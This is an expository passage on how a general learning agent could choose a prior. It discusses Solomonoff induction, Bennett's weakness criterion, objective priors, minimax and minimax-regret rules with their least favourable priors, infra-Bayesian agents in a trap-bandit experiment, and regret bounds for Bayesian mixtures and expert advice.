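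The proof uses a standard correspondence between codes and probabilities, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out. Each hypothesis with weight w gets a codeword of ⌈−log₂ w⌉ bits, which is −log₂ w rounded up. Then 2^(−length) is at most w and greater than w/2. Since the weights add up to 1, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix-free code with given lengths exists exactly when this sum is at most 1, so one exists here.

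Suppose someone has seen ten zeros in a row and considers three hypotheses that all fit. Their prior strongly favours the strangest one:

| Hypothesis | Weight w | −log₂ w | Code length | Codeword | 2^(−length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zeros, then ones forever | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Zeros, with a one in every hundredth place | 0.15 | 2.74 | 3 | 100 | 0.125 |
| Zeros forever | 0.05 | 4.32 | 5 | 11000 | 0.03125 |

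In this code, "ten zeros, then ones forever" is the simplest hypothesis. Dividing the last column by its total gives weights of about 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, close to the original prior. A preference for short descriptions meaningfully restricts the prior only once someone has chosen the language.

However an infinite class of hypotheses is listed, every prior must eventually favour those near the start, because at most 100 can have a weight of 0.01 or more. But a prior can still rank the first million in any order. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's method at all. Universal predictors are reliable because they give every computable source some positive weight, and the proof doesn't require shorter programs to get more weight than longer ones.

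### Weakness as a replacement for simplicity

*The Wrong Razor* proposes that an agent should prefer the weakest correct policy, the one compatible with the largest set of further commitments. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, defined weakness in a simpler setting. A hypothesis there is a set of claims from the agent's finite vocabulary that can be true together, and its weakness is the number of possible descriptions that contain it. In one of Bennett's examples, two descriptions contain a one-claim hypothesis and four contain a two-claim hypothesis, so the shortest hypothesis isn't the weakest.

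Bennett proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits a known task maximises the probability that it will also fit a larger one, if all tasks are equally likely. The proof counts the larger tasks that each hypothesis would fit. Suppose there are ten possible decisions in situations the agent hasn't met, and any subset of them may be the correct ones. A hypothesis that allows eight of the decisions covers 2^8 of the 2^10 possible subsets, so it has a 1/4 chance of generalising, while one that allows five has a 1/32 chance.

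Treating all tasks as equally likely is a prior. It amounts to flipping a fair coin to determine whether each decision is correct, so learning about one decision gives no evidence about the others. Bennett himself calls the resulting distribution a prior, and says it is universal only in a very limited sense because it depends on the vocabulary.

He also compared the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication with four bits of input. After 14 of the 16 possible examples, the weakest hypothesis generalised in 68% of the addition trials and the shortest in 24%. After only six examples, the rates for addition were 11% and 10%. For multiplication, the rates after 14 examples were 46% and 21%. The theorem assumes that tasks are drawn at random, and arithmetic was not, so these results are some evidence that weakness helps even when that assumption fails. However, they come from two small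 problems in one vocabulary.

*The Wrong Razor* relies on a less specific assumption, that the requirements the agent hasn't yet seen are exchangeable. The probability of a set of requirements then depends only on how many it contains. Suppose there are ten possible requirements and exactly one will arise. Policy P can meet requirements 1 to 5, and policy Q can meet 3 to 10. Under exchangeability, P succeeds with probability 0.5 and Q with probability 0.8. But if requirement 1 has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1 equally, P succeeds with probability 0.94 and Q with probability 0.09.

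Exchangeability is therefore an assumption about the prior. It assumes less than a complete prior does, because Q does at least as well as P however many requirements arise, so the agent doesn't need to know how likely each number is. De Finetti's theorem, on which Young also relies, makes the connection exact for infinite sequences by showing that an exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from an unknown distribution, with a prior over the possible distributions.

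The assumption also depends on how one counts requirements. If someone divides requirement 1 into ten more specific ones, there are 19, of which P meets 14 and Q meets 8, so exchangeability over the new list favours P. *The Wrong Razor* presents weakness as the quantity that stays the same under every recoding. Renaming the requirements leaves the count unchanged, but dividing one of them changes it, so weakness depends on the agent's vocabulary much as simplicity depends on the reference machine.

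### Objective priors in statistics

Statisticians also have rules for deriving a prior without relying on anyone's opinion. Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946 to make the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to the unknown parameter. The resulting prior is the same whether the statistician works with a coin's probability of heads or with its odds. Reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, maximise the information the statistician can expect to gain from many repetitions of the experiment. With a single continuous parameter, they normally agree with Jeffreys's rule.

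Both rules start from a given model, and changing the experiment can change the prior. For a fixed number of flips of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, Jeffreys's prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). If the plan is to flip until the first head, it is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). Suppose the first head comes on the fourth flip. The same flips then give a posterior mean for θ of 0.30 if the plan was to flip four times and 0.22 if it was to stop at the first head.

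This is a serious obstacle for a general agent, because its policy determines which experiments it performs, and the prior was supposed to help choose that policy. Jeffreys's rule also requires a continuous parameter, which the class of computable environments lacks. The reference prior gives equal weight to each of finitely many distinguishable hypotheses, but equal positive weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1.

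### Doing without a privileged prior

On the subjectivist view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, nobody needs to find the right prior. Rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating by Bayes's rule, but no particular prior. A prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and nobody can justify them absolutely. Sterkenburg compares this with the "no free lunch" results in machine learning, according to which every learning algorithm needs assumptions that make it succeed in some situations and fail in others.

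*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* similarly suggests that one could regard the choice of machine as a feature. For example, a machine like Hibbard's could turn the intelligence measure into a test of chess.

Subjectivists have to accept that an agent with a dogmatic prior is coherent, so they cannot call it irrational for never trying anything new, but they can still decline to build it. A designer who thinks the two environments in the two-action example are equally likely will calculate an expected value of 0.725 for trying the new action and 0.5 for never trying it. This is a good reason to reject the agent with w = 0.08, but only for someone with roughly the designer's beliefs. Another designer who considers ν₁ very unlikely could consistently prefer the agent that never tries the new action.

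## Minimax and minimax regret as replacements for a prior

A designer who doesn't want to defend a prior can drop the prior's weights and judge each policy by its worst result in any environment of the class. The minimax rule selects the policy whose lowest value is highest or, if outcomes are losses, whose highest loss is lowest. Minimax regret applies the same test to regret, so it penalizes a policy only for missing reward that another policy would have earned in the same environment.

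Minimax and minimax regret can disagree. In the earlier two-action example with γ = 0.9, never trying the new action has value 0.5 in both environments, while trying it first has value 1 in ν₁ and 0.45 in ν₂. A minimax agent therefore always takes the familiar action, giving up a possible gain of 0.5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.05. These two amounts are the worst-case regrets of never trying the new action and of trying it first. An agent that minimises its worst regret therefore tries the new action with probability 10/11, which limits its regret to about 0.045 in both environments.

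Neither minimax nor minimax regret uses a prior. But under fairly general conditions, a policy that either rule selects is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and the class of environments and the losses determine that prior.

### The minimax theorem and least favourable priors

John von Neumann proved the central theorem in 1928, for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose there are finitely many states, risks are finite, and the statistician may randomise. If the risk set includes its boundary, then

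min over rules of max_j R(θ_j, δ) = max over priors of min over rules of Σ π_j R(θ_j, δ)

The left side, V, is the smallest worst-case risk that any rule can guarantee. The right side is the average risk of the best rule under the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes this average as high as possible.

The proof uses the same geometry as the complete class theorem. No rule has a risk below V in every state, so the risk set has no point in common with the set of points whose coordinates are all below V. A hyperplane between the two sets gives non-negative weights π_j that add up to 1 and satisfy

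V ≤ Σ π_j R(θ_j, δ) for every rule δ.

A minimax rule has a risk of at most V in each state, so its average risk under π is at most V. No rule has an average below V under π, so the minimax rule is Bayes-optimal for π. Under any other prior, the minimax rule's average is also at most V, so π is least favourable.

Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that the same argument works for regret. Regret is measured against the best achievable payoff in each state, which doesn't depend on the rule, so under a given prior the rule with the lowest average regret also has the highest average payoff. In the two-action example, the least favourable prior for regret gives ν₁ a weight of 1/11, the weight at which a Bayesian is indifferent about trying the new action.

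The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the state is a whole number, the statistician also names a whole number, and the loss is 1 if the statistician's number is smaller and 0 otherwise. However the statistician randomises, the expected loss is close to 1 in some sufficiently large states, so the worst case is 1 for every rule and doesn't distinguish between them. Yet under any countably additive prior, naming a large enough number brings the average loss arbitrarily close to 0, so no prior is least favourable in the theorem's sense.

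### Estimating the bias of a coin

A standard example shows what kind of prior the theorem supplies. A statistician flips a coin n times, sees X heads and estimates the probability of heads, p. The loss is the squared error. Consider estimates of the form (X + a)/(n + 2a), which treat the coin as if it had already landed heads a times and tails a times. The risk is

[ np(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)² ] / (n + 2a)²

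Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the terms in p cancel when 4a² = n. For n = 100 this gives a = 5, so the estimate is (X + 5)/110 and its risk is 25/12,100, or about 0.00207, for every p.

This estimate is the Bayes estimate for a Beta(5, 5) prior, a bell-shaped distribution centered on 1/2. It is also minimax, because any other estimate has an average risk of at least 0.00207 under that prior and so has at least that risk for some p.

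The sample mean X/100 has risk p(1 − p)/100, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.0025. The minimax estimate has lower risk only when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71. At p = 0.9, for example, the sample mean's risk is 0.0009, less than half that of the minimax estimate.

The trade-off looks worse for large samples. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published 1954) works through the case of 100,000 flips. The minimax estimate is then better than the sample mean only when p is within about 0.04 of 1/2, and never by as much as 1%. Savage calculates that anyone who gives less than 84% probability to p being between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the sample mean.

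The implied prior also changes with the number of flips, n. It is uniform for n = 4, Beta(5, 5) for n = 100 and Beta(50, 50) for n = 10,000. A statistician who held these priors as beliefs would become more confident that the coin was nearly fair just by planning to flip it more often. The implied prior also depends on the loss. Dividing the squared error by p(1 − p) makes the sample mean minimax, and its least favourable prior is uniform for every n.

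### Wald, Savage and the ladder

In *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli (2011) traces the minimax rule in statistics to a paper Wald published in 1939. Wald thought that a solution to a statistical problem should not depend on having a prior, and said that without one it "seems reasonable" to minimise the maximum risk. He used priors only as a mathematical tool for proving theorems. According to Savage, the only further justification Wald offered was that the rule might appeal to some people.

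Savage considered minimax "utterly untenable" when applied to payoffs rather than regret. In his example, a person owns a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one lowers utility by 1. Using it lowers utility by 10 if it is defective, because of the injury, and raises utility by 1 if it is sound. If the ladder is defective, any plan that might lead the person to use it has an expected loss greater than 1. Under minimax, the person must therefore throw the ladder away however many tests it passes, unless the tests are infallible.

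Minimax regret does respond to evidence. Throwing the ladder away has a regret of 0 if it is defective and 2 if it is sound, while using it has a regret of 9 if it is defective and 0 if it is sound. Without a test, the person should use the ladder with probability 2/11, which gives an expected regret of about 1.64 in both states. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 90% of the time. The best plan is then to throw the ladder away if it fails the test and use it with probability 20/27 if it passes, which lowers the worst-case expected regret to about 0.67.

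The least favourable prior, however, changes when a belief should not. It gives a defect a probability of 2/11 (about 0.18) when there is no test and 2/3 when a test is available, even though the ladder is the same and nobody has seen a test result yet.

Savage defended minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases where the worst regret is small compared with what is at stake. Someone who disputes the choice then cannot point to an alternative with a smaller worst regret. But he saw no general case for the rule. One of his examples was an even-money bet, in the early 1950s, that American cars would no longer have internal combustion engines by 1970. Minimax regret recommends flipping a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would have thought it wise to bet against it.

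The rule can also give a strange answer after a lot of data, as in a medical example that Lim and Park take from the economist Jörg Stoye. Coin flips assign 1,100 patients to two treatments. Treatment A succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients and treatment B in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule compares the surplus of successes over failures, which is 100 for A and 98 for B, so it selects the treatment with a 55% success rate over the one with 99%. Every least favourable prior in this problem assigns probability 1 to the true success rates differing by about 0.023, so no amount of data can change that assumption.

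Coin flips almost never split patients this unevenly, so the rule's advance guarantee hardly depends on what it prescribes in this case. But the problem also arises in less unusual samples. In simulations with 1,000 patients, Lim and Park found a non-negligible chance that the rule would select one treatment while a conventional significance test favoured the other, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1. A decision maker who adopts the rule in advance may therefore want to abandon it after seeing the data.

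### Options that nobody chooses

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option can change which of the old options minimax regret selects. Suppose there are two states, the decision maker cannot randomise, and the options have these payoffs:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Worst regret without c | Worst regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| b | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
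| c | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

With only a and b available, minimax regret selects a. Adding c raises the best payoff in state 2 from 5 to 12, which adds 7 to the regret of both a and b in that state. Minimax regret then selects b, although the payoffs of a and b haven't changed.

Randomising doesn't remove the problem. With only a and b available, the best mixture puts probability 6/11 on a. If we add an option that yields −100 in state 1 and 11 in state 2, the best choice becomes b with certainty, even though the new option is again never chosen.

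Savage agreed that a rule with this property cannot identify the best option, and compared it to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. But he replied that nobody had claimed it could, and that anyone with a consistent ranking that also obeys his sure-thing principle already has a prior in effect. The sure-thing principle requires a choice between two options to ignore the states in which they have the same result. In a new preface written in 1971, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

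Anderson and Zachary (2022) warn in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that firms could exploit this effect when planners use minimax regret to choose infrastructure projects. A firm could submit a proposal that has no chance of winning but changes which of the others wins.

### Axioms for each rule

Defenders of worst-case rules have answered with axioms, which are conditions on a ranking of options that people might accept before knowing which rule follows. Two axioms account for most of the disagreement. Menu-independence requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when other options become available. Independence requires it to stay the same if a coin flip decides whether both are replaced by the same third option.

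Maximin satisfies menu-independence but violates independence. Suppose one bet pays 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and another pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Both have a worst case of 0, so they tie. A coin flip between the two bets has an expected payoff of 0.5 in both states, so maximin ranks it above a coin flip between the second bet and itself, which still has a worst case of 0. Minimax regret violates menu-independence but satisfies independence if the coin flip applies to every option on the menu.

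According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proved that the two conditions, together with some less disputed ones, imply maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution, which is a prior.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler kept menu-independence and weakened independence, requiring it only when the third option has the same result in every state. They added an axiom of ambiguity aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. The resulting rule is maxmin expected utility, in which the decision maker has a set of priors and ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. The set may contain a single prior, every possible prior, or anything in between. The theorem derives the set from the decision maker's preferences but doesn't show which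 set to use, just as the complete class theorem doesn't show which prior to use.

Stoye gave the corresponding defence of minimax regret. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains, one of his axioms weakens menu-independence, requiring only that the ranking stay the same when the added option is not strictly the best in any state. The axiom doesn't cover adding option c in the table, which is the best option in state 2. Stoye also assumes symmetry, which prevents the ranking from treating any state as more likely than another. This is a reasonable way to express complete ignorance, but it also excludes the knowledge that made people reject the bet on car engines.

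*A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight desirable properties for a decision criterion. No commonly used criterion has all eight, and the paper shows that a refined version of minimax regret has them all only in certain problems. Chernoff drew up a similar list in the 1950s. After he dropped one requirement, the only criterion that met the rest was to treat all states as equally likely, which is itself a prior and is impossible for an infinite list of environments.

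### All computable environments

All policies tie under the minimax rule when the class contains every computable environment. One of these environments gives a reward of 0 at every step whatever the agent does, so the lowest value of every policy is 0. Restricting the choice to admissible policies, as Wald would have done, does not break the tie, because every policy is admissible for this class.

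That environment doesn't affect minimax regret, since no policy can get any reward there. But every policy has high regret in some other environment. Let A be the set of actions and fix a secret string of k actions. For the first k steps, the environment gives no reward and no clue about the string. After that, it gives a reward of 1 on every step if the agent's first k actions matched the string, and 0 otherwise.

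There are |A|^k such strings, and a policy's probabilities of producing them add up to 1. So for any policy there is some string that it produces with probability at most |A|^(−k). In the environment with that string, the best policy has value γ^k and the agent's policy has a value of at most |A|^(−k) · γ^k. Its regret is therefore at least

(1 − |A|^(−k)) · γ^k

With two actions, γ = 0.99 and k = 6, this is 63/64 × 0.941, or about 0.93. A program can run such an environment given only its string, so the class contains all of them. No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below about 0.93, where the maximum is 1.

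A small change to the environments shows which policies minimax regret selects. Let the environment pay 1 at each step while the agent keeps to the secret string, 1 forever if it completes the string, and 0 forever after its first mistake. Averaged over all strings, any policy gets through t steps without a mistake with probability |A|^(−t). As the strings get longer, the average regret of any policy therefore approaches

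1 − (1 − γ)/(|A| − γ)

which is about 0.990 for two actions and γ = 0.99. A policy that always chooses at random, with equal probabilities, guarantees exactly this bound. In any environment, it has a probability of |A|^(−t) of making the same first t choices as the best policy, and so it earns at least that fraction of the best policy's expected reward at step t.

So minimax regret isn't vacuous here, but it selects an agent that acts at random. Any deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of 1, because some environment gives reward 1 forever only if the agent's first action differs from the one the policy prescribes. The random policy improves on this by less than 0.01. As long as every reward so far has been 1, favouring any action would raise the worst-case regret, so an agent that had received full reward for choosing the same action ten times would still have to choose its eleventh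 at random. After a lower reward, the agent can deviate somewhat from random choice, but minimax regret doesn't determine how.

The weights behind this bound treat every secret string as equally likely, so all policies tie on average, as they do under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior. Declining to weight the environments therefore gives much the same result as using a prior under which the agent learns nothing from experience.

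### Minimax over a smaller class

The worst case becomes informative again if the class of environments is small enough. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) studied Markov decision processes in which the agent always sees the current state. They proved that the minimax theorem holds for both expected reward and average regret when there are finitely many such processes, with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps. They used regret in their experiments because an unrestricted opponent could otherwise set all rewards to zero.

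Their least favourable priors depend on details that are not evidence about the environment. For a two-armed bandit with a discount factor of 0.9, the least favourable prior they found was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which puts slightly more weight than a uniform prior on success rates close to 0 and 1. With more arms or a discount factor closer to 1, the least favourable prior concentrates more around 1/2. An agent that used this prior as its belief would have to expect different success rates because it cared more about the future.

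Buening and colleagues also point out that finding the least favourable prior isn't enough to identify a minimax policy, because several policies may be Bayes-optimal for that prior and only a particular mixture of them may be minimax. In the ladder example with a test, throwing the ladder away whatever the result and using it whenever it passes are both Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior. Their worst-case regrets are 2 and 0.9, compared with 0.67 for the right mixture.

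In experiments with sets of 16 randomly generated processes, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret, which it was designed to minimize, than the policy optimal for a uniform prior. A more informative test used an infinite class of processes with five states and two actions, where the algorithm could only approximate the minimax policy. Buening and colleagues compared three policies across six priors, and this approximation was the most robust. They left open whether the minimax theorem extends to such infinite classes.

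### Infra-Bayesianism

A small class, however, may not contain the true environment. The real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so the agent cannot hold a complete model of it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism since 2020 to deal with this. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of environments instead of a single one. It can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent assumes the worst about the rest.

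Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working version for simple problems. Each element of a hypothesis consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. If f is the total reward of a history, the value of a policy is

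min over the set of ( λ · E_μ[f] + b )

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is the lowest expected reward over the set. The offset b matters when the agent learns. Updating each distribution separately by Bayes's rule can make an agent abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, as a small example shows.

Suppose a light turns red with probability 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2. If it doesn't turn red, the agent receives a reward of 1. If it does, the agent must choose x or y, and cannot randomise. Choosing x gives 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, while choosing y gives 0.2 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. Before the agent sees the light, the plan to choose x has an expected reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, while the plan to choose y has 0.28 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. The plan to choose x therefore has the better worst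 case, 0.9 compared with 0.28. But once the light is red, an agent that ignores what it would have received otherwise compares a worst case of 0 for x with 0.2 for y, and switches to y.

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps, as an offset, the reward it would have expected from the branch that didn't happen. After the red light, environment 1 has a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1, and environment 2 has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9. The totals are the same as before, so the agent still chooses x. A final rescaling doesn't affect the ranking. If the set contains only one element, the procedure reduces to Bayes's rule.

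An infra-Bayesian agent can also average over some questions, using ordinary weights, and take the worst case over others, so the designer has to decide which questions get a prior.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit problem with a hidden danger. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a 50–50 prior over which arm was the 0.7 arm, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both questions.

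| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior. Its median regret was still 595.2.

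The infra-Bayesian agent therefore did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior in the risky worlds, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, and a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose that arm 99 times out of 100, avoiding the other arm after learning that it gave rewards more often.

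The same figures show how confident of safety a Bayesian agent had to be to choose the better-paying arm. If w is the probability that the world is risky, that arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10w, which falls below 0.3 once w exceeds 0.04. A Bayesian agent that gave the danger a probability of 5%, or 50%, would also have avoided the arm once it knew which one it was. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of caution over 99% confidence in safety, but a moderately cautious prior would have provided much the same protection.

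Another of their experiments gives weaker evidence. One arm's success rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other's from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents used for comparison had priors that put all their weight on one corner of this range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led to the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent's. They also note that their hypothesis sets are small and that regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

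### Who chooses the set

The set of hypotheses in the trap experiment determined what the agent would be cautious about. Suppose the designer adds a third kind of world, in which the danger is on the worse-paying arm. On a single pull with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the better-paying arm now has a worst-case expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, and the other arm has 0.3 − 10 = −9.7. An agent that knows which arm pays more, and doesn't randomise, now chooses the arm it previously avoided. A Bayesian who gave the third kind of world a probability of one in a million would hardly change its estimates. In a worst-case calculation, a possibility has either its full effect or none, so including it can matter more than choosing between two moderate weights.

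Anderson and Zachary found the same sensitivity in infrastructure planning. If a planner chooses a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, and costs are well behaved, at most two scenarios determine the minimax answer, however many the analysis includes. With n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios do. They conclude that minimax often replaces arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They discuss a compromise that requires each extreme scenario to be less probable than a corresponding central one, without giving either an exact probability. This limits the influence of the extremes, but the planner must judge which scenarios are extreme.

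Savage suggested reading the minimax rule as a way for a group, such as a jury, to compromise between members with different priors. Instead of the loss in each state, the group considers the expected loss under each member's prior, and it chooses the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. An opinion then has the same influence whether one member holds it or all but one do, which Savage called "flagrantly undemocratic". In practice, he thought, a single investigator would apply the rule on behalf of a whole field, and would leave out opinions that almost all educated people consider superstitious.

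Choosing a set can still be easier than choosing a prior. An engineer may know that a component fails between 1% and 5% of the time without having any view on how likely each rate in that range is. A policy with a good worst case over the range has a guarantee that holds at every rate in it, and people can accept that guarantee without agreeing on weights. For a general agent, it is difficult to find a set that contains the world but excludes the secret strings.

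## Regret bounds when mistakes can be undone

In a secret-string environment, one wrong action can lose the agent all its later reward, so no policy can guarantee low regret. Much better guarantees are possible when a mistake reduces only the current round's reward and the agent can still do well in the next. The prior then adds a one-off term to the bound. For a predictor that starts with weight w on the right hypothesis, this term is only the logarithm of 1/w, because the predictor sees the evidence whatever it predicts. For an agent that has to try an action to learn about it, the term may be proportional to 1/w.

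### What a prior costs a predictor

Suppose a predictor gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the predictor's total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x as a whole. A mixture ξ = Σ w_k μ_k gives x at least as much probability as any one term in the sum:

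ξ(x) ≥ w_k μ_k(x)

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ_k(x) − log₂ w_k

The mixture therefore loses at most −log₂ w_k bits more than component k. Sterkenburg emphasises that this holds on every sequence, whether or not μ_k or any other component generated the data.

If a mixture gives its best component a weight of 1/2, it loses at most 1 bit more than that component over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0001 bits per round. If the weight is 2^(−20), about one in a million, it loses at most 20 bits more, or 0.002 bits per round. The limits on the total extra loss are the same after a million rounds.

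The same argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the sequence is binary and deterministic, and the predictor always guesses the symbol to which ξ gives the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, ξ gave the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the log loss. The total log loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the weight on the true sequence, so the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) errors. Hutter proves this for any finite alphabet in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. Under the universal prior, w is 2^(−K), so Solomonoff's method makes at most K errors on a sequence whose shortest program has K bits.

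No predictor can improve on this bound in general. For example, there are 1,024 sequences that start with any ten bits and continue with zeros. If they all have equal weight, the bound allows ten errors, and any predictor that doesn't randomise will get its first ten guesses wrong on one of them.

If the source is random, even a predictor that knows it makes errors. Let E be the expected number of these after n symbols, and let D = ln(1/w). Hutter proves that the mixture's expected number of errors exceeds E by at most

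D + √(4ED + D²)

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who knows this always guesses heads and expects 3,000 errors in 10,000 flips. A mixture that gives the true source a weight of 1/2 makes at most about 92 more errors on average. With a weight of 2^(−20), the limit is about 422. These limits grow with the square root of the number of flips, so the extra errors per flip tend to zero.

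Hutter extends the result to decisions with any bounded loss, such as whether to carry an umbrella or wear sunglasses. He has to assume that the decision doesn't influence what happens next. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so a wrong choice spoils only one day and doesn't make the next day's weather less informative.

### Classes too large for a weight on every member

The bound is useful only if some component with positive weight predicts well. A class such as all coins, with every possible probability of heads, is too large for a prior to give each member a positive weight. Ryabko proves that mixtures still do well there. Let L_n(μ, ρ) be the expected total log loss of predictor ρ on n symbols from source μ, in excess of the loss of a predictor that knows μ. Then for any class of sources and any predictor ρ, there is a mixture ν of countably many members of the class such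 that

L_n(μ, ν) ≤ L_n(μ, ρ) + 8 log₂ n + smaller terms

for every μ in the class and every n. The smaller terms are of order log log n. The main term is about 106 bits for 10,000 symbols and 159 bits for a million, which is 0.01 and 0.00016 bits per symbol.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the class, so someone with a good predictor for any class, Bayesian or not, would lose little by replacing it with a suitable mixture. But the mixture depends on the class and on ρ, and an unsuitable prior over the same components can fail badly even if it gives every component a positive weight. In one of Ryabko's examples, component k produces k zeros and then ones forever, and the actual data are all zeros. If the prior weight w_k is proportional to 1/k², the mixture's probability of another zero approaches 1, and it loses about 14 bits on the first 10,000 symbols. If w_k is 2^(−k), it loses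 9,999 bits, because at every step after the first it gives equal probabilities to a zero and a one.

A constant cannot replace the logarithmic term in general either. Ryabko considers all binary sequences that contain only zeros from some point on. A forecaster who always gives both symbols probability 1/2 loses exactly n bits on the first n symbols of any of them. As n grows, any mixture has almost all its weight on sequences whose last 1 came before step n. This leaves so little weight for the others that the mixture loses more than n bits on at least one of them. The excess has no upper limit, though it may grow very slowly.

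### Data from outside the class

These results about large classes assume that a member of the class generates the data. However, if the data can come from anywhere and the members serve only as predictors to compete with, Ryabko constructs a class for which some predictor has vanishing regret per symbol against the best member, but every Bayesian combination of the members has regret that grows in proportion to n.

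The alphabet is 0, 1 and 2, and p is a fixed number below 1/2. There is one expert for each sequence of zeros and ones in which the share of ones tends to p at a certain rate. As long as the data have matched its sequence, the expert assigns probability p to 1 and 1 − p to 0. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 forever.

When p = 0.1, an expert loses about 0.469 bits per symbol on its own sequence, the entropy of a coin with that bias. A predictor that treats the data as flips of this coin loses the same amount, and mixing in two other simple forecasts lets it compete with the experts on all other data too. But a Bayesian combination of the experts loses about 0.938 bits per symbol, whatever the prior over them. It loses 0.469 bits because even the right expert treats the data as random, and about the same again, on average over the sequences, because its prior has to divide its weight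 among exponentially many possible beginnings.

The construction requires an uncountable class. For a countable class, a mixture that gives each member k a positive weight w_k has regret of at most −log₂ w_k against that member, whatever the source of the data. The class of computable predictors is countable, so Solomonoff's method does not have this problem even if the data are uncomputable. Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the true source, even when no predictor can do very well on all of it.

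### Prediction with expert advice

Prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, doesn't assume that a true source generates the outcomes. In each round, N strategies announce predictions, the learner combines them into its own, and then the outcome is revealed. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the strategy with the smallest total loss. The aim is to bound this regret for every sequence of outcomes.

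Copying the strategy with the best record so far does not guarantee low regret. Suppose one strategy always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the current leader's prediction. The learner is wrong in every round, although one of the two strategies is right at least half the time. Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that no rule can avoid this if it must answer 0 or 1 without randomising. The learner can hedge by predicting a weighted average, such as 0.5. Randomising also works, but only if the outcomes don't depend on the learner's coin flips.

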